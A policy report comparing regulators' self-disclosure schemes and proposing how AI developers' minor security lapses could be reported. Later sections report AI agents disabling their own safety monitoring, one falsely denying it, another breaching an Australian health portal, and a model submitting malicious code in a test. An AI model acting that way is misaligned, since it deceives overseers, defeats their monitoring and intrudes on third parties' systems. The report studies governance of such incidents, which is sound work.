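A larger discount led the students to disclose more accidents but also made them less careful. When the fine for a disclosed accident fell to $0.97, disclosures nearly doubled, from 43 to 80. Accidents rose to 112, which was 22% more than when students had no option to disclose.

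The trade-off was harder to avoid when students had to pay to find out whether an accident had occurred. Theory suggests that the fine must then fall to about $0.97 before disclosure is worthwhile, because the discount also has to cover the cost of finding out. Students had about 7% more accidents under this rule than with no disclosure option, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

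This is a warning for NERC, whose lenient tracks offer a larger discount than any in the table. But the students only had to pay a fine, whereas a utility must also fix the violation and document the case, which gives it some reason to be careful. The students also played for about $15, with no managers to answer to and no regulator who would remember them the next year. The experiment is good evidence that very low penalties can reduce care, but it doesn't show how much less careful utilities might become.

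### Nuclear plants, airlines and exporters

Three other American regulators have made similar bargains, but with different rules about who must find the violation and what the regulator forgives.

| Programme | Who must find the violation | What the regulator forgives | What does not qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-cited violations | The plant or an inspector | The formal notice and any fine | Most deliberate violations and some repeats |
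| Aviation voluntary disclosure | The company, before the regulator learns of it | The fine | Deliberate violations, or those that cast doubt on the company's fitness to operate |
| Aviation employee reports | Usually the employee | A fine or licence suspension | Crimes, drug or alcohol use, falsification, and intentional disregard for safety |
| Export-control fast track | The company, before the government learns of it | A formal penalty | Significant violations |

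The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has the programme most like NERC's compliance exception. The NRC generally uses non-cited violations for problems of very low safety significance. The plant must restore compliance within a reasonable time and enter the problem in its corrective action programme, which staff use to track faults until they fix them, but it doesn't have to send the NRC a written response.

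The NRC names the plant in a public inspection report, although it withholds the details of security violations. It also stations its own inspectors at each plant, so it relies less than NERC does on what companies choose to report.

Close supervision did not guarantee consistent decisions. In 2013, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the NRC's findings from 2000 to 2012. Plants in the western region had more than two and a half times as many lower-level violations per reactor as those in the Southeast. The difference may have been due to worse plants or stricter inspectors in the West. Six Regional Entities enforce NERC's standards, so differences between their caseloads could be just as hard to interpret.

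The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has stricter conditions for airlines and other aviation companies. A company must report promptly, stop the violation immediately and agree with the FAA on a comprehensive fix. If it does, it receives a letter of correction instead of a fine.

FAA officials did not enforce these conditions in a case involving Southwest Airlines. In March 2007, Southwest disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for fuselage cracks on dozens of aircraft. An FAA supervisor let the airline keep flying the planes for several days, on more than 1,400 flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general later concluded that the FAA office had become too close to the airline. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest agreed in 2009 to pay $7.5 million.

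The FAA also encourages employees to report their own mistakes. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, a pilot or mechanic reports to a committee that usually includes the airline, the FAA and the employee's union. The committee decides whether to accept the report and what should change. This helps with a problem that leniency towards companies can miss, which is that a technician may hide a late patch for fear of discipline.

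In 2009, the inspector general found that the programme was used inconsistently because FAA guidance was inadequate, and that the FAA was not making full use of the reports to identify national safety trends.

An older scheme, dating from 1975, lets aviation workers send confidential reports to the space agency NASA. In 2004, GAO pointed out that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national programme for measuring the scheme's overall effectiveness.

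The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces controls on exports of sensitive goods and technology. In 2022 it created a fast track for minor or technical violations that companies disclose. The bureau aimed to close these cases within 60 days, with either a warning letter or a letter saying it would take no action. An exporter might qualify if it had made an unimportant mistake on a form or claimed the wrong licence exemption when another would have applied.

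The bureau wrote the fast track into its regulations in September 2024. Companies could submit a short account of minor violations and combine several in one quarterly report, much as utilities do in self-logging. The bureau had already announced in 2023 that, when setting penalties for significant violations, it would count a deliberate decision not to disclose against the company. NERC has also made minor violations easier to report, but it has done less to increase the penalties for hiding serious ones.

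### Which findings apply to utilities?

Utilities may show the same pattern that Pfaff and Sanchirico found. They mostly report lapses in frequent tasks such as patching, while FERC's auditors have found control centres in the wrong risk category and contractors whose work nobody checked. Utilities may be disclosing the violations that are easiest to find and missing those that take difficult judgment to recognize.

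NERC could test this by comparing self-reports with audit findings for each standard and risk level. Neither the Regional Entities' auditors nor EPA's inspectors choose their targets at random, so some difference would appear even if companies were fully candid. But a difference as large as the one Pfaff and Sanchirico found would be hard to dismiss.

EPA's method of calculating fines would not explain such a pattern among utilities, since a compliance exception carries no fine, however much the utility saved by breaking the rule. Fear of private lawsuits is also a weaker explanation, because the public lists omit utilities' names in security cases. The effort of finding violations is more likely to matter, since a utility can compare two lists of dates much more easily than it can tell whether it has misunderstood which rules apply to a control centre.

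Toffel and Short's findings support giving lighter audits to some utilities that report themselves, but a Regional Entity probably learns less from a disclosure than EPA does. EPA may know little about a factory before the factory reports a violation, while a Regional Entity has usually dealt with a utility for years and seen its earlier reports, repairs and audits.

The better results in that research were for facilities with clean records, meaning that regulators had not cited them for violations. If a Regional Entity instead treated few self-reports as a clean record, it would favour utilities that never looked for violations. Past audit results would be a safer basis for deciding which utilities deserve lighter audits.

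A utility also receives notice of an audit, whereas the students in Murphy and Stranlund's experiment faced the same 60% chance of one each time. The utility could therefore save money by waiting for the notice before looking for its mistakes. EPA's 21-day deadline doesn't prevent this, because it starts only when the company discovers the violation. It would be better to give full credit only for violations that a utility reports before it receives the notice.

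The Southwest case also suggests that regulators can become too familiar with the companies they oversee. Regional Entities deal repeatedly with the same companies, which helps them notice when a utility breaks its promises but may also make them reluctant to penalise it. FERC checks their work through an annual review of closed cases, but Southwest's paperwork could have looked satisfactory while its aircraft were still flying without the required inspections. Someone from outside the Regional Entity would have to check the equipment to catch a similar failure at a utility.

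## What must AI developers report about security lapses today?

AI developers must report some serious incidents, but none of the main AI safety laws in the United States or the European Union clearly requires them to report a minor control failure. Suppose a developer is 20 days late patching a server that stores model weights, the model's learned parameters. NERC encourages utilities to report lapses like this and has a routine way to close the cases. The AI developer doesn't have to tell anyone, even though it may have broken the law by failing to follow its own security policy.

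Other laws, such as those on data breaches, also apply to AI companies, but they mainly protect people's personal information, not model weights.

### What counts as an incident in three American states

California acted first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Since January 2026, these companies have had to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

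- Somebody accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The company loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
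- A model deceives the company to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in tests designed to provoke such deception does not count.

Only the last kind can occur without harming anyone. If a thief copied all of a company's model weights, the theft alone would not require a report.

The company must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. On the state's form, the company gives the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company doesn't have to explain the cause or the repair, which a good self-report from a utility would cover.

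New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same four categories but allows only 72 hours for reporting, from when the company has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

The first version of the RAISE Act was broader. It covered theft of weights, unauthorised access to them and a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", according to National Law Review. Even that wording might not have covered one late patch, since the failure had to be critical. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, brought key definitions closer to California's, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. But the new office may consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could extend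 the duty to smaller lapses without a new law.

Illinois also adopted the four categories and the 72-hour deadline in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Companies there must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

In all three states, the time limit for reporting starts only when the company learns of the incident. A company with poor monitoring may therefore have less to report than a careful one.

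### The European code covers stolen weights

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply, but companies may choose another (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

Under the code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Such breaches explicitly include the theft of weights, whether or not anyone is hurt, and a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. The deadline is two days if the model's involvement leads to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

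The first report goes to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. It covers the chain of events, the harm and the company's response. A final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must also analyse the root cause. These reports are much closer to what NERC wants from a utility than the short description the American states require.

The table compares the four sets of rules.

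| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is theft of weights reportable if nobody is hurt? | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes |
| Main deadline for a security incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 5 days |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
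| Can the public obtain it? | No | No | No | No, under the AI Act's confidentiality rules |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Promised reward for prompt reporting | None | None | None | None |

The states' fines apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, but smaller developers of these models must also report incidents. The European fines come from the AI Act, not the code. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

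None of these rules includes a safe harbour, a promise of lenient treatment for companies that report themselves. The European code does say that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. Companies may also get some credit for following the code as a whole, since the AI Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine.

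### One forgotten account

A hypothetical example shows how much the rules leave out. An engineer leaves an AI company on a Friday, and the company forgets to close her account on a server that stores the weights of an unreleased model. The account stays active for four days, as the badge did in the earlier utility example.

| What happens during the four days | The three states | EU code |
|---|---|---|
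| Nobody uses the account | No report | No report |
| Somebody logs in but copies nothing | No report | Report only if the breach is serious |
| Somebody copies the weights, but nobody is hurt | Usually no report | Report |
| Somebody copies the weights, and people are injured as a result | Report | Report |

The company makes the same mistake in every row. A utility could report it in the first row, when it only has to close the account and find out why nobody did so sooner, but the American states might not hear about it until the last row, when someone else already has the model.

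The European code comes closest to covering the first row. At least once a year, companies must assess whether they have followed their own safety and security framework, including any lapses and the reasons for them. If a lapse could recur, the company must plan how to prevent it. A forgotten account would belong in this assessment if the framework required the company to close accounts promptly.

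The company must give the AI Office its framework and a report on each model it releases, along with any updates. The code does not explicitly require the company to send the assessment, but the AI Office can ask for records of how the company manages risk. The assessment is therefore a little like a self-log that the regulator doesn't routinely collect.

### Breaking the law without having to report it

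California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the requirements are identical in California and New York. They are nearly identical in Illinois, where they begin in 2028.

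A minor lapse can therefore be illegal. If a company promises in its framework to install patches within 14 days on servers that hold unreleased weights, but takes 34 days, it has violated the framework. California could seek a fine of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation, but the law does not require the company to report the late patch.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, firms report themselves in return for a lower penalty. California's law sets the same maximum penalty whether or not a company confesses, which gives companies a good reason to stay silent. Unless the Attorney General chose to be lenient, a company would gain from confessing only if it was certain to be caught.

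Holding AI companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to be vague. It is harder to show that a company broke a promise to install patches "promptly" than a promise to install them within 14 days. Utilities cannot choose vaguer wording, because the CIP standards set the 35-day deadlines for them. An AI company can also change a promise it finds too hard to keep, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

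Even if a company doesn't report a lapse, it may not make materially false or misleading statements about how well it follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they tell the Attorney General that their company has broken the law. A security engineer in such a role could therefore report the late patch even if the company did not. California's law has no equivalent of the Regional Entity audits that a utility has to worry about if it stays silent.

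### Outside auditors

Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, each company must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results.

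The auditor must describe any material deviations from the rules, explain them and assess the company's internal controls in detail. One late patch would probably not be material. But an auditor who found that nobody was responsible for patching the servers would have good reason to mention it. Regional Entities similarly treat a broken process more seriously than an isolated mistake.

Outsiders may learn little about such findings. The company must publish the report within 30 days, but it can remove details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity. Regulators are also entitled only to a redacted copy. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the company must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

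An audit could also expose a company to a fine, because the Attorney General could investigate any deviation from the company's framework that the audit makes public. The law does not provide for a smaller fine if the company finds and fixes the deviation before the audit.

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House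 was considering whether to make the accord binding.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines followed a meeting between the six companies and the administration's AI task force (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

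Those standards could matter more for minor lapses than any of the reporting laws. If they set a deadline for closing a former employee's account, for example, auditors could measure every company against the same rule, but if they only require suitable controls, auditors will have to rely on each company's own promises, as in Illinois. The accord's published outline covers controls, audits and board oversight, and it is unclear whether the government would hear about individual lapses.

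### What companies disclose voluntarily

Some companies have admitted to breaking their own rules, though no law required them to. In October 2024, Anthropic announced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety and security measures for increasingly capable models. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) also includes the results of the company's first review of how well it had followed the old version.

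Anthropic found a few shortcomings. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and it had been unclear about how to record changes to some of its tests. It had also run some evaluations without standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

This looks a lot like a utility's log of minimal-risk violations, and it shows that an AI company can publish minor lapses without giving attackers useful information. But nobody outside the company had to confirm the risk rating, and readers could not tell whether the list was complete. The lapses also concerned testing more than security, and a company has better reasons to withhold details about security lapses.

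In a more serious event in early 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology, according to the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they did not think a foreign government was involved. The three state laws would not require OpenAI to report a similar theft today, since it injured nobody.

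OpenAI has since become more open about some incidents. By 16 October 2026, it had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Four days later, it described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

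Those two cases resemble the fourth kind of incident in the state laws. California would require a report only if the agents' behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and OpenAI makes that judgment first. The company said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation for it. Because such reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one. From January 2027, California will publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without company names.

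Voluntary disclosures can also leave out the most useful details. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and saw examples, omitted from the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, but outsiders who relied on the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

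### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI may not have noticed the breach immediately, so the delay does not prove that it deliberately withheld the news.

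California's law was already in force but probably did not require a report. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, which rules out the categories that depend on injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category applies only if a model deceives its developer.

The European code might have required a report to the EU's AI Office within five days if the breach was serious enough. But none of these rules requires an AI company to tell the organisation whose system its model broke into, even though that organisation usually most needs to know.

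The case also shows why a company might hesitate to disclose a breach. Although the effects were minor, the prime minister called the breach "completely unacceptable", and his government began planning stricter rules for AI. Some of that anger may have been about the delay in reporting, and if so, an earlier report would have helped OpenAI. But a company deciding whether to report its next minor breach can't be sure that governments will react less harshly if it reports promptly.

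### Has the Federal Trade Commission's investigation made companies less open?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

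In theory, the investigation could discourage companies from disclosing security lapses. The FTC is using its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that admits to breaking its security policy also provides evidence that its earlier promises were misleading. Companies may also become more reluctant to record minor lapses internally, because the FTC can demand the documents. Pfaff and Sanchirico's model of self-auditing predicts this reluctance.

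The investigation could also encourage disclosure. If the FTC will obtain the documents anyway, a company gains less by keeping an incident quiet and may prefer to explain it first. Publishing a policy and then secretly ignoring it could be deceptive too.

So far, both companies have continued to disclose incidents. Days after the FTC confirmed the subpoenas, OpenAI described the agents that had weakened its monitoring. In the same month, Anthropic published an assessment of a test in which one of its models submitted malicious code to a real software project, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That disclosure is weaker evidence of candour, because the UK AI Security Institute had run the test and already knew what happened.

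These disclosures show that the investigation did not stop the companies from publishing cases, but it may still have affected what they publish. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from May or June, around or before the start of the investigation. If OpenAI publishes fewer cases from later months, its agents may be misbehaving less, or the company may be publishing more slowly or less candidly. Regulators would need to see its internal records to tell which.

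## How could a regulator treat AI developers' minor security lapses?

A regulator could close cases of minor security lapses by AI developers without a penalty once the developer has fixed the problem, as NERC does for utilities. It would need stricter limits than NERC's, because one lapse could let somebody steal a model's weights, and nobody can undo such a theft. Published proposals for regulating AI include many of the parts such a scheme would need, but they give little detail on handling an ordinary lapse, such as a forgotten account.

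### What others have proposed

In an early proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers tell governments about safety incidents, near misses and internal procedures that had failed. Because a report could expose a company to lawsuits, they suggested safe harbours, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation, to protect companies from liability arising from their reports. They also wanted penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

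*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines safe harbours in terms that resemble EPA's Audit Policy, with lighter penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. But the safe harbours it recommends would protect auditors and outside researchers, not developers.

Several proposals cite NERC as a model for regulating AI. Christopher Covino argued in CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* that Congress would accept an industry body under government oversight more readily than a new regulator. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) also names NERC as a precedent for an industry-funded AI regulator. Under Google's proposal, audit reports would be confidential, and companies could respond to an auditor's findings and submit a plan for correcting them before the report became final.

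Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, prefers a regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. If a company disputed a violation, the regulator would try to settle the case by having the company fix the problem instead of punishing it. The regulator could watch repeat offenders more closely, while a government agency dealt with major violations. Thomas notes that enforcement is the least developed part of such proposals.

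*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes relying on government examiners instead. ARI would never penalise a company for a truthful disclosure alone, and would protect companies that correct their own filing errors in good faith. It proposes these protections for reports on how far AI has automated a company's research, so they don't clearly extend to security lapses.

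AI companies have been wary of broad immunity. Anthropic (2026) said that compliance with a federal scheme should not by itself protect a company from liability under state law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) opposes "blanket safe harbors" and proposes requiring companies to report unauthorised access to sensitive weights. Neither position rules out leniency for minor lapses. A regulator could decline to fine a company for a forgotten account and still let people sue if somebody used the account to harm them.

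A regulator could also encourage employees to report what their company does not. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers they studied suffered retaliation. They drew their cases from lists of notable whistleblowers, so that share may not be typical. They recommended anonymous reporting, legal protection and a reward, perhaps 10–30% of any penalty collected.

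An employee would receive nothing for reporting a lapse that the regulator closed without a penalty. But if the company had hidden the lapse and paid a $2 million penalty for doing so, the reward would be $200,000 to $600,000. Whistleblowers would also make a company more likely to be caught if it didn't report a lapse. In the earlier example, where writing up a lapse costs $5,000, raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 20% cuts the penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile from $45,000 to $20,000.

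Except where a named source makes the suggestion, the options that follow are inferences from the experience of NERC and other regulators.

### What counts as minor, and who decides?

The simplest definition of a minor lapse is one that caused no harm. A regulator could apply this definition quickly, but it would also cover serious lapses that caused no harm only by luck. FERC rejected it for utilities for that reason.

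A regulator could instead publish a list of lapses that qualify. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a recommendation by Ortega that AI developers decide in advance which events to report. A list makes the rules predictable and avoids arguments afterwards. However, a single entry could cover lapses of very different seriousness. A "late patch", for example, could affect a meeting-room screen or the server that stores the model weights.

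Assessing the potential harm of each case, as NERC does, deals with that difference better, but it takes longer and gives companies a reason to understate the risk. A sensible compromise might be to assess each case but never count a few kinds of lapse as minor, such as those that let one person copy unreleased weights without anyone else's approval. If such a lapse had only a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to a theft that did $10 billion of damage, the average cost would still be $1 million per lapse.

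An AI developer knows its own systems best, so it could make the first rating of each lapse. But Boeing's case shows the danger of leaving too much to the company. According to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing had come to certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself before two of the planes crashed. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator said they felt undue pressure from management.

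An outside auditor is more independent, but may hesitate to upset a client that pays its fees. Government staff avoid that conflict but are hard to recruit. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each. But judging how serious a forgotten account is takes a security specialist, not an AI engineer. The company could therefore propose a rating, and the regulator's own staff could decide.

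### When must the company report, and how does it prove the repair?

A short deadline lets the regulator warn other companies that may have the same problem, but early reports are often incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests that companies could later supply facts that are hard to establish at first. A quarterly log costs less and gives the company time to find the cause, but the regulator could take weeks to notice a dangerous lapse recorded in it.

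ARI's plan for reports on automated research combines quarterly filings with a separate report within four business days of a major change. A regulator could do the same for security by requiring a brief notice within a few days of a lapse on systems that store model weights, and letting developers record other lapses in the log.

If the deadline runs from discovery, a company can postpone it by not looking for lapses. The regulator could encourage monthly checks by refusing leniency for any account that stayed open for more than 30 days. It would be better to apply this limit only to lapses that the company did not report itself, because a company that found a two-year-old account would otherwise have a good reason to keep quiet.

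The regulator could accept the company's word that it has fixed a lapse, ask it to keep evidence of the repair, or inspect the repair before closing the case. Accepting the company's word takes little work but makes false claims easy. Inspecting every repair is more reliable but would be too slow for NERC, though perhaps not for a regulator that oversees only a few companies. A second check six months later would show whether the repair had lasted.

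Google has suggested that companies respond to audit findings before the report is final. This would encourage quick repairs, but it could also hide how often problems occur unless the final report still listed the ones the company had fixed.

### Should an executive sign, and should inspectors arrive unannounced?

ARI would require each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework. Thomas suggests that the regulator could require the safety officers who approve a company's evaluations to hold a licence. Officers would then have a personal reason to refuse to approve a false statement, because losing the licence could end their career at any AI company.

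The same idea could apply to security repairs, but an executive who had to sign for each one might soon sign without reading. A quarterly signature on a page showing the number of lapses, the repeats and the overdue repairs would probably work better, though it could not replace an inspection.

Random checks would test whether the reports were complete. Unannounced checks are more accurate than the scheduled audits that utilities face, but they disrupt work, and every inspector with access to sensitive systems creates another security risk. ARI proposes a permanent team of examiners similar to the one that supervises the largest American banks. The team would need fewer special arrangements for each visit, though its members might become too close to the company.

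A regulator could also directly test how well a company detects its own lapses. Suppose it asked the company's security chief to create 20 accounts for fictitious contractors, with no real access, and let their contracts end. If staff closed 15 accounts on time and the monthly check caught four of the five they missed, the company would have detected 80% of its lapses. If it then reported only two of those four, the regulator would also learn that the company doesn't report every lapse it finds. The test would fail if the security chief warned the staff.

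### How should repeats count, and when should a company lose the privilege?

Counting repeat lapses is simple, but it could punish the companies that look hardest for their mistakes. A company that reports ten unrelated lapses may be safer than one that reports two with the same cause. A regulator can avoid this problem by judging repeats by cause, as Regional Entities can, but companies could describe the same cause in different ways.

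A company could automatically lose lenient treatment after, say, three repeats of a lapse. Companies would know the limit in advance, but one with two repeats would be tempted to hide a third. Leaving the decision to the regulator avoids that incentive, though officials may be reluctant to act against a company they deal with every week.

Kolt and colleagues proposed a more gradual penalty for their voluntary scheme. Companies would pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. A regulator could similarly keep part of a company's deposit after a failed repair and withdraw the privilege completely after a false report. But a deposit would have to be very large to matter to the biggest AI companies.

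### Who else may use or see the reports?

AI companies may hesitate to report lapses if other agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could use the reports against them. If nothing limited that use, a company's lawyers would probably advise it to report as little as possible. The regulator could promise complete confidentiality, but that might help a company conceal fraud.

A middle course would stop other agencies from using a report of a minor lapse as evidence for a fine over that lapse. They could still bring a case using evidence they found themselves. The protection would not cover false reports, serious violations or claims by people who were harmed. Congress would probably have to pass a law to bind the other agencies and the states.

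Publishing violations raises the same conflict for AI companies as it does for utilities. Naming companies puts pressure on the careless ones but may discourage others from reporting their own lapses, while secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the regulator's work. In September 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's framework for advanced models had no process for companies to report certain real-world incidents publicly.

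As a compromise, the regulator could publish anonymous statistics. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends broad categories instead of narrative descriptions, with enough reports in each category to protect privacy. If six companies reported 40 late account closures between them, the total would reveal little about any one company. But employees at rival companies might guess who was responsible if there were only two reported lapses on systems that store model weights. The regulator could wait and publish several years of such cases together.

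### A contractor's account stays open for 12 days

In a hypothetical case, a contractor who maintains the system that stores an AI company's model weights finishes work on 1 June. The rules require the company to close her account within 24 hours. Her manager forgets to send the form requesting this, and the account stays active until 13 June, when an employee finds it by comparing the list of accounts with the list of current contractors. The account has been active for 12 days since she left, 11 of them in violation.

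The company closes the account that morning. It also cancels any access keys she created, because a key can sometimes keep working after the account is closed. If one had worked until 20 June, the violation would have lasted until then. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that reporting schemes often leave unclear whether an incident's "end date" is the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped.

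Next, the company checks the system's logs, which are complete and show that nobody used the account. It sends the regulator a brief notice on 16 June. The company also has to show that the risk was low at the time, and can point to three protections:

- The account let her monitor the storage equipment but not open or copy the weights.
- It worked only from a company laptop, which she returned on 1 June.
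- Nobody could copy weights out of the system without approval from two employees.

By the end of June, the company has checked the accounts of all 80 contractors who left in the past year and found no other late closures. It has also found that the late closure happened because the personnel system closes employees' accounts automatically, but contractors' accounts depend on a manager's form. So the company makes every contractor's account expire on the last day of the contract unless somebody renews it.

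The company files its full report on 10 July. An examiner reads the logs at the company's office, confirms the limits on the account and tests the new expiry dates. The regulator closes the case without a penalty in August. In January, the examiner checks 15 contractors who left after the repair and finds that all their accounts closed on time.

Any of the following facts would bar this lenient treatment.

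| Changed fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Somebody used the account after 1 June | The lapse led to unauthorised access, even if nothing seems to be missing |
| The logs cover only eight of the 12 days | The company cannot show what happened on the other four |
| The contractor could copy unreleased weights alone | One login could have caused a permanent loss |
| Nine other former contractors still had access, and nobody was responsible for closing accounts | The company had no working process |
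| The company had promised automatic expiry after an earlier case but never introduced it | The earlier repair was false or incomplete |
| Staff noticed the account on 4 June but left it open | The company knowingly allowed the violation to continue |
| A manager changed the records to show that the account closed on 2 June | The company or its employee tried to deceive the regulator |

A developer that lost lenient treatment would not always face a large fine. If the logs were missing because a disk had failed, the regulator might investigate fully and then impose a small penalty or none. The altered records would deserve a much harsher response, even if nobody had used the account.

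### How well does the comparison with utilities hold up?

NERC oversees well over a thousand companies, while only a handful of developers build the most advanced AI models. A regulator of these developers would see fewer cases to learn from, find it harder to keep reports anonymous, and might become dependent on the companies it oversees. But it could also examine each case more closely. If six companies each reported 50 minor lapses a year and each lapse took two days to check, the work would take 600 working days. About three full-time inspectors could therefore check every report, whereas FERC and NERC rely on small samples.

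AI systems also change faster than the grid. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A repair that works in June may be irrelevant by September if the company has moved its model weights to a different system.

NERC's own record adds to this concern. It created a task force on data centres and other large electricity users in August 2024, but IFP (2026), a think tank that wants faster action, says binding duties for data centres are unlikely before 2028. IFP asked FERC to order security standards for these data centres, mainly to protect the grid rather than AI model weights. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2025) criticises NERC for not adapting well enough to a grid with more renewable power.

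An AI regulator could reduce the problem by writing rules that specify results. For example, a rule that companies must close a former contractor's access within 24 hours makes sense whichever storage system a company uses. Thomas also suggests letting the government agency set deadlines for new rules and write the rules itself if the industry body does not respond adequately. This would speed up rulemaking, but rushed rules may need more corrections.

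A more basic difficulty is that a lapse is a violation only if it breaks a rule. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) say in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of assessing frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly concluded that most of what OpenAI's proposed system would need to function, including ways to measure risk, did not yet exist.

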